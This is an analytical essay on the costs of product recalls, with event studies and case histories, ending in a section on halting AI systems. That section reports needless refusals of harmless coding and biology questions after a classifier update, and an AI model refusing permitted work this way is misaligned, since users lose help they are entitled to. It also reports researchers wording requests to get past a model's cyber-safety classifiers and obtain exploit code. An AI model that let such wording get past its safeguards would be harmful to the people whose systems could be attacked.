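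Other researchers have found small but statistically significant falls in share prices. Pruitt and Peterson found significant losses after recalls outside the car industry. So did Davidson and Worrell, who found larger losses when firms had to replace or refund a product than when they only checked or repaired it. Thomsen and McKenzie found that share prices fell after meat and poultry recalls for serious hazards but not for minor ones. Chu and colleagues found the largest losses among makers of drugs and cosmetics. Bromiley and Marcus studied car recalls and concluded that the losses were too small to stop manufacturers from selling defective cars.

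The table gives the average abnormal returns from these studies, as Zhao and colleagues summarise them. The studies counted days from the Wall Street Journal's report of the recall, which usually appeared the day after the official announcement.

| Study | Recalls | Day before the report | Day of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jarrell and Peltzman | 116 of cars, 1967–1981 | −0.81% over three days | |
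| Pruitt and Peterson | 156 of other products, 1968–1983 | −0.40% | −0.36% |
| Bromiley and Marcus | 119 of cars, 1967–1983 | −0.32% | −0.32% |
| Davidson and Worrell | 133 of other products, 1968–1987 | −0.36% | −0.12% |
| Thomsen and McKenzie | 252 of meat and poultry, serious hazard, 1992–1998 | not given | −0.40% |
| Thomsen and McKenzie | 189 of meat and poultry, lesser hazard, 1992–1998 | not given | +0.20% |
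| Chu and colleagues | 269 of other products, 1984–2003 | −1.10% | −0.60% |

A typical recall costs shareholders between 0.5% and 2% of the firm's value. Johnson & Johnson lost 15% in a few days, but it had far more at stake than a firm does in a typical recall. Tylenol earned about a sixth of its profits and had been linked to seven deaths, so the case is a poor guide to how an ordinary recall affects a share price.

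Bromiley and Marcus were responding to economists who thought that stock market losses would deter firms from selling dangerous products, making further regulation unnecessary. Jovanovic agrees with Bromiley and Marcus that the losses are too small, even at twelve times the direct cost. He calculates that a recall tax of 60% of the average firm's value, paired with a production subsidy, would give firms the right incentive to take care. But his model doesn't let firms choose whether to announce a defect. When they can choose, a heavy recall tax would also give them a reason to keep quiet, as does the prospect of a fall in the share price.

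### Recalling before or after someone is hurt

In 2009, Yubo Chen, Shankar Ganesan and Yong Liu tested whether investors react favorably to early recalls, using 153 recalls of American consumer products between 1996 and 2007. They called a recall *proactive* if the firm announced it before anyone had reported an injury or incident, and *passive* if it came after such a report.

The 38 proactive recalls, which firms made before anyone had been hurt, had an average abnormal return of −0.59%. The 115 passive recalls averaged +0.10%, too little to distinguish from no effect. For a company worth as much as Johnson & Johnson was in 1982, the difference of 0.69 percentage points would have been nearly $60 million, slightly more than the after-tax cost of the Tylenol recall. Zhao and colleagues' summary of the paper lists smaller groups, but proactive recalls again did worse, with a return of −0.6%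 for 24 recalls, compared with +0.38% for 65 passive ones.

Chen, Ganesan and Liu thought that investors take a proactive recall as a sign of serious trouble. In their account, investors assume that a firm that withdraws a product when nobody has complained must know something bad and expect heavy losses if it waits. Any credit investors give the firm for acting responsibly does not outweigh their alarm.

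Another explanation is that the two groups of investors learned the bad news at different times. Suppose two firms sell the same faulty heater. One finds the fault and recalls the heater before any accident, and its shares fall 3% that day. The other says nothing, and its shares fall 4% when a newspaper reports a house fire. When it recalls the heater a month later, investors already expect the recall and the price hardly moves. A study that looks only at the day of each recall will record a 3% loss for the careful firm and almost none for the other, although the careless firm lost more.

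Chen, Ganesan and Liu's result is therefore good evidence that an early recall brings bad news forward, but weak evidence that it costs shareholders more in the end. To show a larger eventual loss, they would have to follow firms that recalled early and firms that waited, starting from the moment each learned of the defect. Researchers can seldom find that date, and other news makes estimates over a longer period less reliable. A one-day measure also leaves out the accidents that an early recall prevented.

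By Chen, Ganesan and Liu's definition, the national Tylenol recall was passive, even though it was voluntary, because it came after seven deaths. Johnson & Johnson's shares began to fall when the medical examiner named the brand on 30 September, five days before the recall, so an event study that started on 5 October would have missed much of the damage. The 0.69-point difference is not evidence against Burke's decision, because he could no longer recall the capsules before anyone was hurt.

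Investors can welcome a reversal when they already know that customers are unhappy, as Coca-Cola's return to its old recipe in 1985 shows. According to Maloney, the company's shares fell by more than 5% when it announced the new formula and rose by about 2% when it brought back the old one. The comparison with a recall is loose because nobody was in danger.

### Evidence on the other side

Zhao, Li and Flynn studied 42 recalls by companies listed on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges between 2002 and 2011 and found that shares lost less after proactive recalls than after passive ones, the opposite of the American result. The average abnormal return was −2.21% on the day after the announcement. Measured against each share's usual daily movement, it was −0.45 for the 19 proactive recalls and −1.10 for the 23 passive ones. They suggest that Chinese investors take a proactive recall as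 a sign of a responsible company with a minor defect.

But the 19 proactive recalls were all of cars, and only one car recall was passive, so the comparison is mostly between carmakers and other firms. The six food recalls did worst, at −1.87. They included milk products contaminated with melamine, an industrial chemical, and pork containing a banned feed additive. The eleven drug recalls, all passive, averaged −0.62, barely worse than the −0.52 for cars. The results may therefore show only that contaminated food alarms investors more than car defects do. The single passive car recall did badly, at about −1.8, but one recall is too few to draw a conclusion from.

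Researchers also disagree about whether a government order makes a recall worse for shareholders. Davidson and Worrell found that shareholders lost more when the government ordered a recall than when the firm chose it. Rupp found that car recalls started by the government did not cost shareholders more.

In 2017, Meike Eilert and co-authors studied car defects that American regulators were investigating and measured how long each manufacturer took to recall the car after the investigation opened. They found that investors penalised delay. Manufacturers also tended to take longer when the problem was more severe, although safety would require the opposite.

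This contradicts Chen, Ganesan and Liu less directly than it seems to. Once regulators have opened an investigation, investors know that there may be a defect, and a manufacturer that delays adds to their doubts. Before anyone outside the firm knows of a defect, the recall itself reveals it. Shareholders may therefore lose money on the day a firm is first to reveal a problem, and also when it is slow to act on one that is already public. Burke faced a public problem from the first morning.

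The early-recall penalty of 0.69% of a company's value equals about 4% of the value of a product line that makes up 17% of the company, as Tylenol did. Adding this to the cost of withdrawing Tylenol in the break-even model raises the break-even probability from 27% to 31%. That overstates the effect, because part of the fall in share price reflects refunds and lost sales that the calculation already includes. The penalty might change a close decision, but it would give a manager who expected a serious accident no reason to wait.

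### Being the first firm in an industry to recall

A firm also has to consider what its competitors are doing. In *Hiding in the Herd*, Ujjal Mukherjee and four colleagues analysed 3,117 car recalls over 48 years. They used a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another. It was first used for events such as earthquakes, which set off aftershocks.

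One study found that 73% of car recalls came in clusters. A cluster typically began after 16 days without recalls, lasted 34 days, and included 7.6 recalls after the first. The first firm's stock market loss was up to 67% larger than the losses of the firms that followed.

A firm that recalled soon after the leader lost less than one that recalled towards the end of the cluster. The leader lost more the longer the industry had gone without a recall.

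*Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* (Roddel, 2021) describes how Ford recalled cars with leaky fuel tank valves in August 2017, and within days Honda had recalled fuel tanks and Chrysler had recalled oil hoses. The researchers suggest that carmakers, consciously or not, hold back recalls until a competitor has gone first. They say this may be one reason for long delays such as Toyota's over unintended acceleration, which they associate with 37 deaths, and General Motors' over faulty ignition switches, which they associate with 124.

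Recalls can cluster even if no firm is waiting for another to go first. Carmakers buy parts from the same suppliers, so a defect that one firm finds can lead others to check their own cars. A recall may also prompt regulators to press other manufacturers. The Ford, Honda and Chrysler recalls involved different parts, which makes a shared supplier less likely, but the carmakers could still have found unrelated faults in the same week. Still, the smaller losses for followers show that a firm could gain by waiting.

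As an inexpensive remedy, the researchers propose requiring carmakers to report when they first became aware of a defect. The Food and Drug Administration requires this of drug and medical device makers, so it can measure how long they took to recall a product. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which oversees car recalls, had no such requirement at the time of the study. The rule would not change the stock market loss for the first firm to announce a recall, but it would make waiting for a competitor to go first riskier, because anyone could see afterwards how long a firm had known about the defect.

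## Other withdrawals that helped or harmed the firm

Carmakers that wait for a rival to issue a recall before issuing their own expect the recall to hurt them. Yet one of the best-known recalls after Tylenol's is a car recall that people credit with establishing a new brand's reputation. Other recalls are cautionary examples. The firms faced very different problems, so it helps to compare them on the same points: who caused the fault, whether it had hurt anyone, who decided on the withdrawal, how long the product was off the market, what fix customers could see, and what happened to sales.

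### Withdrawals remembered as successes

Toyota launched Lexus, its luxury brand, in the United States in September 1989 with a large saloon called the LS 400. Three months later it recalled every LS 400 it had sold, about 8,000 cars. The Seattle Times' *Lexus Is New Kid On The Dock* (1990) reported that only two customers had complained, one about a brake light and the other about the cruise control.

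The cruise-control fault was potentially dangerous. Lexus' *Explanation of Campaigns* (1989), a notice to dealers, described a part that might stick at its last setting and keep the engine from returning to idle speed. But Lexus already had an improved part when it wrote to dealers on 1 December, and its *Service & Parts Manager Letter* (1989) gave 5 December as the date for writing to owners. Dealers collected many of the cars from owners' homes and returned them washed and with a full tank.

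SlashGear's *How Lexus' First Ever Recall Cemented Its Name As A Luxury Carmaker* states the usual view in its title. The sales figures neither support nor contradict it. Toyota (1988) had aimed to sell 75,000 Lexus cars in the first full year and sold roughly 64,000 in 1990, as the American economy entered a recession. That was a strong start for an unknown luxury brand, but Lexus had almost no earlier sales for comparison, and nobody knows how many cars it would have sold without the recall.

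Mercedes-Benz handled its best-known recall badly at first. In October 1997 the company's new small car, the A-Class, overturned when a Swedish magazine, Teknikens Värld, swerved it as if to avoid an elk. Mercedes played down the result, but within weeks it had stopped deliveries, recalled the cars already on the road and decided to change the suspension. It also fitted every A-Class with electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid and was until then a feature of expensive cars. Deliveries resumed after about three months, at a cost of some 300 million Deutschmarks, and Mercedes eventually sold about a million of the first model.

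Buyers could not see stability control working in a showroom, but motoring journalists could repeat the swerve and report what happened. People outside the company could therefore check the repair, as they could the seals on a Tylenol bottle.

Toyota and Mercedes also acted when they had sold few cars and hoped to sell many more. In Ben-Shahar's model of recalls and lawsuits, a firm hesitates to recall mainly because past customers may sue, and it hesitates more when past sales are large relative to future ones. For a car that has been on the market for a few weeks or months, the ratio of past to future sales is close to zero. In the tenth year of a model's life, the same fault would have meant far more cars to repair and far fewer future sales to protect.

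Maple Leaf Foods, a Canadian meat company, was in a much worse position. In August 2008 health officials traced an outbreak of listeriosis, a bacterial infection, to sliced meat from its Toronto plant, and 22 people died. The company first recalled two products, then within about a week recalled everything the plant made. Michael McCain, the chief executive, apologised on television, accepted that the company was responsible, and said he was ignoring its lawyers and accountants. Maple Leaf later agreed to pay up to C$27 million to settle claims.

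Under Coombs's theory of blame, the outbreak should have damaged Maple Leaf far more than tampering would have. The company lost money in 2008 and made a profit again in 2009, but these results are only a rough measure of customers' trust because it also sold bread and fresh pork and was struggling with high costs before the outbreak. McCain's candour probably did the company less legal harm than it would have in a case like Vioxx. Laboratories had already matched the bacteria in the plant's products to those in the patients, so his apology gave the victims' lawyers little that they could not have proved without it.

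### Withdrawals remembered as failures

In February 1990 a laboratory in North Carolina found benzene, which can cause cancer, in bottles of Perrier, a French sparkling water. The amounts were a few times the American limit, and the FDA said they posed no immediate danger. Perrier recalled its North American stock, about 72 million bottles, and then extended the recall worldwide, to about 160 million bottles in all.

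Perrier's recall of its benzene-contaminated water was voluntary, expensive, and made before anyone was known to be ill, so by the usual measures it was exemplary. But the company kept changing its explanation. It first blamed a worker who had used the wrong cleaning fluid on a bottling line, then admitted that the gas from the spring naturally contained benzene, which its staff had failed to filter out. That was awkward for a firm that advertised naturally sparkling water, and American regulators made it change the label. Perrier was off American shelves for two to three months, and by most accounts its sales there five years later were still only about half their 1989 peak.

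The first explanation hurt because customers had no other way to judge whether the problem had been fixed. The new bottles carried a label identifying them as new production, but nobody can see whether water contains benzene. Drinkers could also switch easily, since rival waters had been taking a growing share of the shelves.

Samsung's 2016 recall of the Galaxy Note 7 failed for a simpler reason. The company replaced phones whose batteries could catch fire, but some of the replacements caught fire too, and Samsung dropped the model within weeks.

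On 30 September 2004, Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx, which it had no way to repair. One of its own trials had found that patients who took the drug for more than 18 months had about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as those who took a placebo. Vioxx had brought in $2.5 billion in 2003, about 11% of Merck's sales. The share price fell 27% in a day, from $45.07 to $33.00, which took roughly $27 billion off the company's value.

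Merck's share price fell by much more than the loss of Vioxx alone would explain, so investors must have been expecting lawsuits and perhaps harm to Merck's other drugs. They had reason to worry, because a trial in 2000 had found more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck had argued that the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart. The company eventually settled most of the claims for $4.85 billion. By the end of 2007 its shares were well above their price before the withdrawal.

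The break-even model shows how different Merck's decision was from Burke's. If nothing survives a withdrawal, r is 0, and the break-even probability becomes

q* = (C + V) / [(1 − k)V + L]

With the earlier values for a line worth 100, where C is 10 and k is 0.2, the firm should withdraw if the chance of a traced accident exceeds 110 / (80 + L), where L is the liability. If L is 20, this threshold is above 100%, so the firm would lose less by continuing to sell the product even if it were certain that the product would hurt people. Withdrawing can pay only if L is above 30. If L is 100, the threshold is about 61%. A drug company whose product has a fault that can't be fixed therefore has a much weaker commercial reason to withdraw it than Johnson & Johnson had, and its decision depends more on conscience, regulators and courts.

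Merck's investors would probably have lost most of what they lost that day even if the company had kept selling the drug, so the fall in its value doesn't measure what the withdrawal cost. The trial results would have come out, doctors would have stopped prescribing the drug, and every further heart attack would have added to the claims.

### The capsule scares of 1986

Encaprin, an aspirin capsule made by Procter & Gamble, often appears in lists of brands that a recall destroyed. On 27 March 1986 an anonymous caller told the company that he had put cyanide in capsules in Walgreen shops in Chicago and Detroit. Citeline's *P&G's ENCAPRIN REMOVED BY WALGREEN CHAIN* reported that Walgreen immediately ordered the capsules out of its 1,170 shops, while Procter & Gamble said it would not recall anything until it knew what had happened. The company and the FDA suspected a hoax because Walgreen had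 no shops in Detroit. The caller had also given a lot number that did not exist, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986).

Retailers removed Encaprin from sale before its maker, Procter & Gamble's drug subsidiary, recalled it. The subsidiary announced on 5 April that it had found no tampering and let the product go back on sale. The company discontinued it in August.

The hoax may only have hastened Encaprin's end, so the case does not show that a recall alone can ruin a brand. The capsules were safe and the interruption lasted little more than a week, but the brand had already been in trouble for two years. It had reached the national market in May 1984, the same month the FDA allowed ibuprofen to be sold without a prescription, and it competed with Tylenol and with cheaper aspirin tablets.

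Other companies faced similar threats within a few months and also kept the products that had been selling well. SmithKline withdrew Contac, a popular cold remedy, and two other capsule products on 21 March 1986 after someone tampered with them. SmithKline's chief executive said in the Los Angeles Times article *Contac Coming Back in Caplets--and Capsules* that Contac would return before the cold season as caplets and in more secure capsules, but that Dietac, a slimming aid whose sales had been declining, would not return.

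When Bristol-Myers left the capsule business that June, it gave up less than Johnson & Johnson had. Pink Sheet's *BRISTOL-MYERS DISCONTINUING OTC CAPSULE BUSINESS* reported that more than 90% of customers for Excedrin and the company's three related brands already took tablets.

Klein and Leffler's theory predicts this pattern, since SmithKline could expect future profits from Contac but few from Dietac. The theory also implies that a brand's recovery after a withdrawal may be better evidence of how strong the brand was beforehand than of how well the firm behaved.

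### A refusal to recall and a recall that came late

In June 1993 a couple in Washington state reported a syringe in a can of Diet Pepsi. Within days, people in more than 20 other states reported syringes and other objects in cans. Pepsi refused to recall anything, and the FDA supported the decision. The cans came from different plants and had been filled at different times, so no single saboteur at a plant could have been responsible.

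In 1982 the same reasoning had cleared McNeil's factories and pointed to a poisoner in the shops, because a capsule bottle could be opened and closed again on the shelf. Drinks cans can't be resealed that way, so the remaining suspects were the people who had opened the cans.

Pepsi released footage of its canning line, where machines turned each can upside down, then filled and sealed it in about a second. It also released a shop's security footage of a customer slipping a syringe into an open can. The police arrested a number of people for making false reports. Sales dipped by about 3% and soon recovered. A nationwide recall would have taken back millions of uncontaminated cans and might have persuaded people that the cans were contaminated.

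Pepsi could safely refuse to withdraw its product because it had good evidence that the chance of harm was close to zero, and could show that evidence to everyone. A company that is merely confident in its product isn't in the same position. Procter & Gamble had similar grounds for suspecting a hoax, but shops made the decision for it.

Johnson & Johnson's own later recalls are an example of withdrawals that harmed the firm. Customers had been complaining since 2008 that some Tylenol products smelled musty, and some said the pills had made them sick. The smell came from a chemical in wooden pallets. McNeil, the subsidiary that made Tylenol, began its recalls in November 2009 and widened them in January 2010, when the FDA criticised it for taking more than a year to act. In April 2010 it recalled well over 100 million bottles of children's medicines and stopped production at Fort Washington,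 the plant that investigators had cleared in 1982.

Congressional investigators then discovered that in 2009 McNeil had hired contractors to buy faulty packets of Motrin, its ibuprofen brand, from shops. The contractors were instructed to act like ordinary customers and not to mention a recall. Johnson & Johnson estimated that it lost about $900 million in sales in 2010, and some products were missing from shops for years. In 2015 McNeil pleaded guilty to a federal charge over metal particles in its liquid medicines and paid $25 million.

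Johnson & Johnson still had its Credo, and was richer and more experienced in recalls than in 1982. But this time the faults were its own, they emerged slowly, and hardly anyone outside the company knew about them at first. A firm in that position can hope that waiting will do no harm, whereas in 1982 the news was out before Burke made any decision.

| Case | Who caused the fault | Harm beforehand | Who acted | Time off sale | What outsiders could check | Sales afterwards |
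|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus LS 400, 1989 | The maker | None known | The maker | A repair visit | The repaired car | About 64,000 Lexus cars in 1990; target 75,000 |
| Mercedes A-Class, 1997 | The maker | A test car overturned | The maker, after bad press | About three months | The swerve, by repeating it | About a million of the first model |
| Maple Leaf, 2008 | The maker | 22 deaths | Health officials, then the maker | Weeks | Very little | Company back in profit in 2009 |
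| Perrier, 1990 | The maker | None known | The maker, after a laboratory test | Two to three months | A new label | US sales about half the 1989 peak five years later |
| Encaprin, 1986 | A hoaxer | None | Shops, then the maker | About a week | Nothing new | Maker dropped it in August |
| Vioxx, 2004 | The maker | Heart attacks and strokes | The maker | For good | No repair possible | All lost |
| Pepsi, 1993 | Hoaxers | None | Nobody recalled it | None | Film of the canning line | Dipped about 3%, then recovered |
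| Johnson & Johnson, 2009–10 | The maker | Complaints of illness | The maker, late, under FDA pressure | Up to several years | Very little | About $900 million lost in 2010 |

The maker caused the fault in three admired cases and in three that went badly, so a firm can recover without an outside culprit. The amount of harm doesn't explain the outcomes either, since the deadliest food scare among the cases counts as a success, while Perrier's went badly although it hurt nobody. Whether outsiders could check the repair matches the outcomes better, with Maple Leaf as the exception. But there are too few cases to separate this from other differences, such as the age of the product and the strength of its rivals. Weekly sales records from a single recall can give better evidence of what a withdrawal costs.

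### Five months without peanut butter

*The Impact of a Product-Harm Crisis on Marketing Effectiveness* (Van Heerde, Helsen and Dekimpe, 2007) examines a recall by Kraft's Australian business, which owned two peanut butter brands, Kraft and the smaller Eta. On 20 June 1996 health officials telephoned the managing director about a possible link between its peanut butter and salmonella poisoning. Five days later Kraft learned that contaminated peanuts from an outside supplier had gone into Eta, and it recalled both brands. Kraft-brand peanut butter used different ingredients, and the company recalled it only as a precaution.

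More than 100 people had fallen ill, and the press and officials accused the company of responding slowly. The recall affected 70% of the country's peanut butter market, and both brands were off the shelves for 21 weeks. Sanitarium, their main rival, told the public that its peanut butter was safe and spent 36 times as much on advertising as before, and its sales tripled.

The researchers had weekly sales, prices and advertising for 1995 to 1999 from one supermarket chain in New South Wales. In a simplified form, with one brand and one kind of marketing, their model is

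change in ln S = b + s × (change in X) + g × (last week's ln S − m × last week's X) + error

S is the brand's weekly sales, and ln S is their natural logarithm, which turns percentage changes into differences. X is advertising, and price enters in the same way. The immediate effect of a change in advertising is s, and m is the effect if the change is permanent. The bracket is the gap between last week's sales and the level that the brand's advertising would support in the long run. For Eta, g was −0.25, so sales closed about a quarter of that gap each week. The researchers allowed b, s and m to take new values after the crisis and compared them with the old ones.

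Four things had got worse for the two brands:

- **Base sales**, which the brand makes without help from advertising or price cuts, fell for both.
- **Their own advertising** worked less well. Before the crisis, a permanent 10% increase in Eta's advertising raised its sales by about 3%. Afterwards the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. For Kraft it fell from about 3.4% to 2.4%.
- **Rivals' prices** mattered more. An 8% price cut by Sanitarium would have cost Eta about 17% of its sales and Kraft 13%. Sanitarium apparently did not realise this, and raised its price by 8% instead.
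- **Their power over rivals** shrank. Eta's advertising even began to help Sanitarium, probably because it told people that peanut butter was safe again and some of them tried the untainted brand first.

Kraft had also become much less able to raise its price. Before the recall, price had no detectable immediate effect on its sales. Afterwards, a 10% increase would have cut sales by about a quarter.

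In its first four weeks back on sale, Eta sold 59% less than in the last four weeks before the crisis, a fall of 0.93 in ln S. By the paper's old estimate, each extra A$1 million of weekly advertising would raise ln S by 13.36, so closing the gap would have taken 0.93 / 13.36, or about A$70,000 a week. By the new estimate of 2.50, it would have taken about A$374,000 a week, permanently. Eta had been spending about A$3,400 a week, and its sales at that chain came to less than A$15,000. No manager could have justified the expense, and the new estimate is so imprecise that advertising may have had no effect. Kraft, whose sales were down 29%, needed about A$32,000 a week. The company spent A$44,000 on Kraft and nothing on Eta.

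Even so, revenue recovered within about a year. Van Heerde and colleagues used the model's pre-crisis values to forecast what each brand would have earned without the crisis. In the second half of 1996, revenue was 90% below the forecast for Eta and 84% below for Kraft. The shortfall shrank to 7% and 6% in the first half of 1997 and was close to zero in the second half. Over the 18 months the two brands lost A$1.86 million at the chain, about nine-tenths of it in the half-year when they were mostly off the shelves. Kraft would have gained far more from returning sooner than from any improvement in its advertising afterwards. Johnson & Johnson could still sell Tylenol tablets while its capsules were off the shelves.

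Over the three years after the return, Eta's average weekly sales were 19% lower than before and Kraft's were 10% higher. Sanitarium kept some of its gains, with sales 47% above their old level. Part of that increase may reflect growth in the market, since the three brands together sold more than before. The study also cannot separate the effect of the recall from the effect of the poisoning, because every shopper in the country had heard about both.

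### Sixty grocery recalls

One crisis at one chain may not be typical. In *Rising From the Ashes*, Cleeren, van Heerde and Dekimpe (2012) studied 60 cases in which a brand withdrew an entire variety of a grocery product in Britain or the Netherlands between 2000 and 2007, for faults ranging from glass in baby food to labels that failed to mention nuts. They compared household panels' purchases in the year before and the year after each withdrawal.

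In the paper's summary figures, the brand's share of its buyers' purchases fell by an average of 34 percentage points. These households had made 39% of their purchases from the brand before, so it would have lost nearly nine-tenths of its business with them. That does not fit the paper's main regression, in which a typical national brand that had not admitted blame lost about six points, too little to distinguish from no change. The smaller figure is far more plausible. Either way, the study is a better guide to what helps a brand recover than to how much it loses.

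Admitting blame did not reduce a brand's share directly, but it made advertising much less useful. In the regression, the estimated effect of extra advertising was 0.54 for brands that had not accepted blame and 0.08 for brands that had. Brands that accepted blame also lost more sales when they raised their prices. Cadbury, for example, accepted blame for the salmonella in its chocolate in 2006, acknowledging that it came from its own production, while Bacardi blamed a packaging supplier for its bursting Breezer bottles.

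Publicity had the opposite effect to blame. The more newspapers reported a recall, the more the brand gained from advertising afterwards, perhaps because the coverage had made people notice the name and they had forgotten why. All 17 British newspapers in the study covered Cadbury's recall, but only one reported Bacardi's. The evidence on publicity is weaker than the evidence on blame. By these estimates, a brand in Tylenol's position, with enormous publicity and no blame to admit, would have gained more from advertising than almost any other.

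Neither the length of the recall nor the type of fault had a detectable effect on a brand's later share. This is consistent with the Australian results, where the long absence cost a great deal of revenue at the time but little after a year. Own-label products suffered less than national brands, probably because shoppers had expected less of them.

Loyal customers cut back the most, which seems to contradict the evidence that a brand's regular buyers protect it. This is partly because a household that gives a brand 80% of its purchases can cut back much more than one that gives it 5%. The seriousness of the fault may also matter. A later review by Cleeren and colleagues reports that Germann and co-authors found committed customers reacted less badly than others to minor recalls but worse to severe ones.

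None of the 60 recalls was as extreme as a crisis with several deaths, and all were voluntary, so the study cannot show whether choosing a recall is better than waiting for an order. According to the same review, Haunschild and Rhee provide some evidence on this from nearly 2,300 American car recalls between 1966 and 1999. Carmakers had fewer severe recalls later if their earlier ones had been voluntary than if regulators had forced them. The benefit came from learning about their own mistakes, so it would not show up as customers' gratitude.

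### Why the famous cases mislead

Teachers, journalists and consultants choose recalls that make a good story, so they usually choose by the result. Suppose that 200 firms each discover that one of their products is dangerous. Half withdraw it promptly and generously, and half do as little as they can. If 60 firms in each group recover, the generous withdrawals made no difference. But someone looking for an inspiring example can choose from 60 generous firms that recovered, and someone looking for a warning can choose from 40 grudging firms that did not. Students who see only those two kinds of case will conclude that a generous withdrawal always leads to recovery.

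To measure how a generous recall affects a firm's reputation, a researcher also has to count the firms that recalled generously and were still harmed, and those that recalled grudgingly and were not. These cases are the least likely to be written up. Perrier is one of the few well-known examples of a generous recall that went badly, and accounts of it tend to focus on the company's confused explanations, which leaves intact the lesson that generous recalls help.

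Many recalls are forgotten, as Toyota's record for 1989 shows. *Toyota Motor Corporation Recalls Reported in 1989*, a copy of the government's records, lists five recalls covering about 567,000 vehicles, of which the two Lexus entries account for 3%. In October, two months before the Lexus recall, Toyota recalled more than 408,000 cars for faulty front seat belts, and hardly anybody remembers that recall.

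Academic research is less selective, but it has gaps. Share prices are public, so scholars who study them can collect hundreds of recalls, but sales data are much harder to get. Cleeren and colleagues point out that three of the studies that measured sales used the same Australian peanut butter crisis. Two of their own papers give opposite summaries of one of those studies, the first that advertising failed to bring buyers back to the affected brand and the second that it was effective. Studies of sales also usually lack a control group, because a national recall reaches every customer at once.

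Counting every case would still not settle the question, because firms do not withdraw products at random. A firm with a strong brand, a healthy balance sheet and a repair ready is more likely both to order a generous withdrawal and to recover afterwards. The best comparison would be between products that shared an owner and a crisis. Kraft and Eta had the same managers, and both brands left the shelves and returned at the same time. The stronger brand, which had not been contaminated, returned to growth, while the weaker one never regained its old sales. The company's willingness to recall cannot explain the difference, because it recalled both.

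## What happened when AI systems were halted

Kraft's peanut butter was missing from Australian shops for 21 weeks. An AI developer can remove its product in minutes, because most AI systems run on computers that the developer controls and customers reach them over the internet. In a *halt*, a developer ends access to a system already in use, for some or all users, temporarily or permanently. In a *rollback*, the developer immediately moves users to an earlier version of the same system. The developer has no stock to buy back, so most of the cost of a halt is lost sales and lost customers.

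### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both ran on the same underlying AI model, which could find and exploit weaknesses in software better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Anyone could buy Fable 5, which had the strongest safeguards the company had ever used. These included *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the model's answer if a request looks like part of a cyberattack.

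Researchers at Amazon found a way past them. They worded their requests so that Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government sent Anthropic an export-control order at 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduced Anthropic's statement on his blog the next day.

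Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the Amazon report revealed little. In the company's tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic had set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it said the Amazon technique had bypassed only this safety margin. The company had an interest in that conclusion, and not everyone accepted it. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) quotes David Sacks, an investor who has advised President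 Trump on AI, as saying that Anthropic "refused to fix" the bypass.

The suspension was ordered, so customers could learn little from it about how careful Anthropic was, although the company made it broader than the order required.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed in return to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity. Some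 American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

Fable 5 was slightly worse when it returned. Its new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during coding and debugging. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article in an AI newsletter, users also complained that the model now refused basic biology questions and that subscribers could use only half their weekly allowance on it before paying extra. Tylenol's seals, by contrast, added a few seconds to opening the bottle but did not change the painkiller.

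### Where the traffic went

Developers who had started using Fable 5 needed a substitute for 18 days. Many could switch easily because they worked through OpenRouter, which offers hundreds of models from different companies. *Quantitative Analysis*, an unsigned article, grouped 446 of these models by maker and counted the *tokens*, or fragments of words, that users sent to each. The table gives each maker's share of the total in the week before Fable 5's launch, the week of the launch and the order, and the last full week of the suspension.

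| Maker | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 23–29 June | Change over the last fortnight, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 6.7% | +6.7 |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% | +1.6 |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% | +0.8 |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% | −1.4 |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 22.1% | −2.4 |
| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 10.6% | −2.6 |
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% | −3.1 |
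| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.3% | −4.3 |

Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% to 17.6% in two weeks, while GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose from nothing to 6.7%. According to the article, GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost.

The table gives little support for that. MiniMax lost 4.3 points in the same fortnight, more than Anthropic, though nobody had suspended its models. Tencent and DeepSeek each lost more than two points. Anthropic's starting figure also came from the week it launched Fable 5, and its share was down only 1.5 points from the week before the launch. Total traffic had grown a third since then, so Anthropic was handling over a fifth more tokens at the end of June than at the beginning.

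GLM's growth began with a new model, not with the suspension. On the Saturday, Sunday and Monday after the order, GLM handled 42, 36 and 50 billion tokens a day, below its usual 63 billion. On Tuesday 16 June Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, which cost about a tenth as much as Fable 5, and traffic jumped to 262 billion. The next day, when anyone could download the model, traffic reached 600 billion. If people leaving Fable 5 had been the main cause, some of the rise should have come on the Monday. Some of them may well have tried GLM-5.2 because they had lost Fable 5, but the counts don't distinguish them from people who just wanted a cheap new model.

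The zero is also doubtful, because at 63 billion tokens a day GLM would already have had nearly 2% of the traffic in early June. Makers that the table doesn't list had almost nothing in the first two weeks and nearly 5% in the last, so the early counts probably left out some smaller models.

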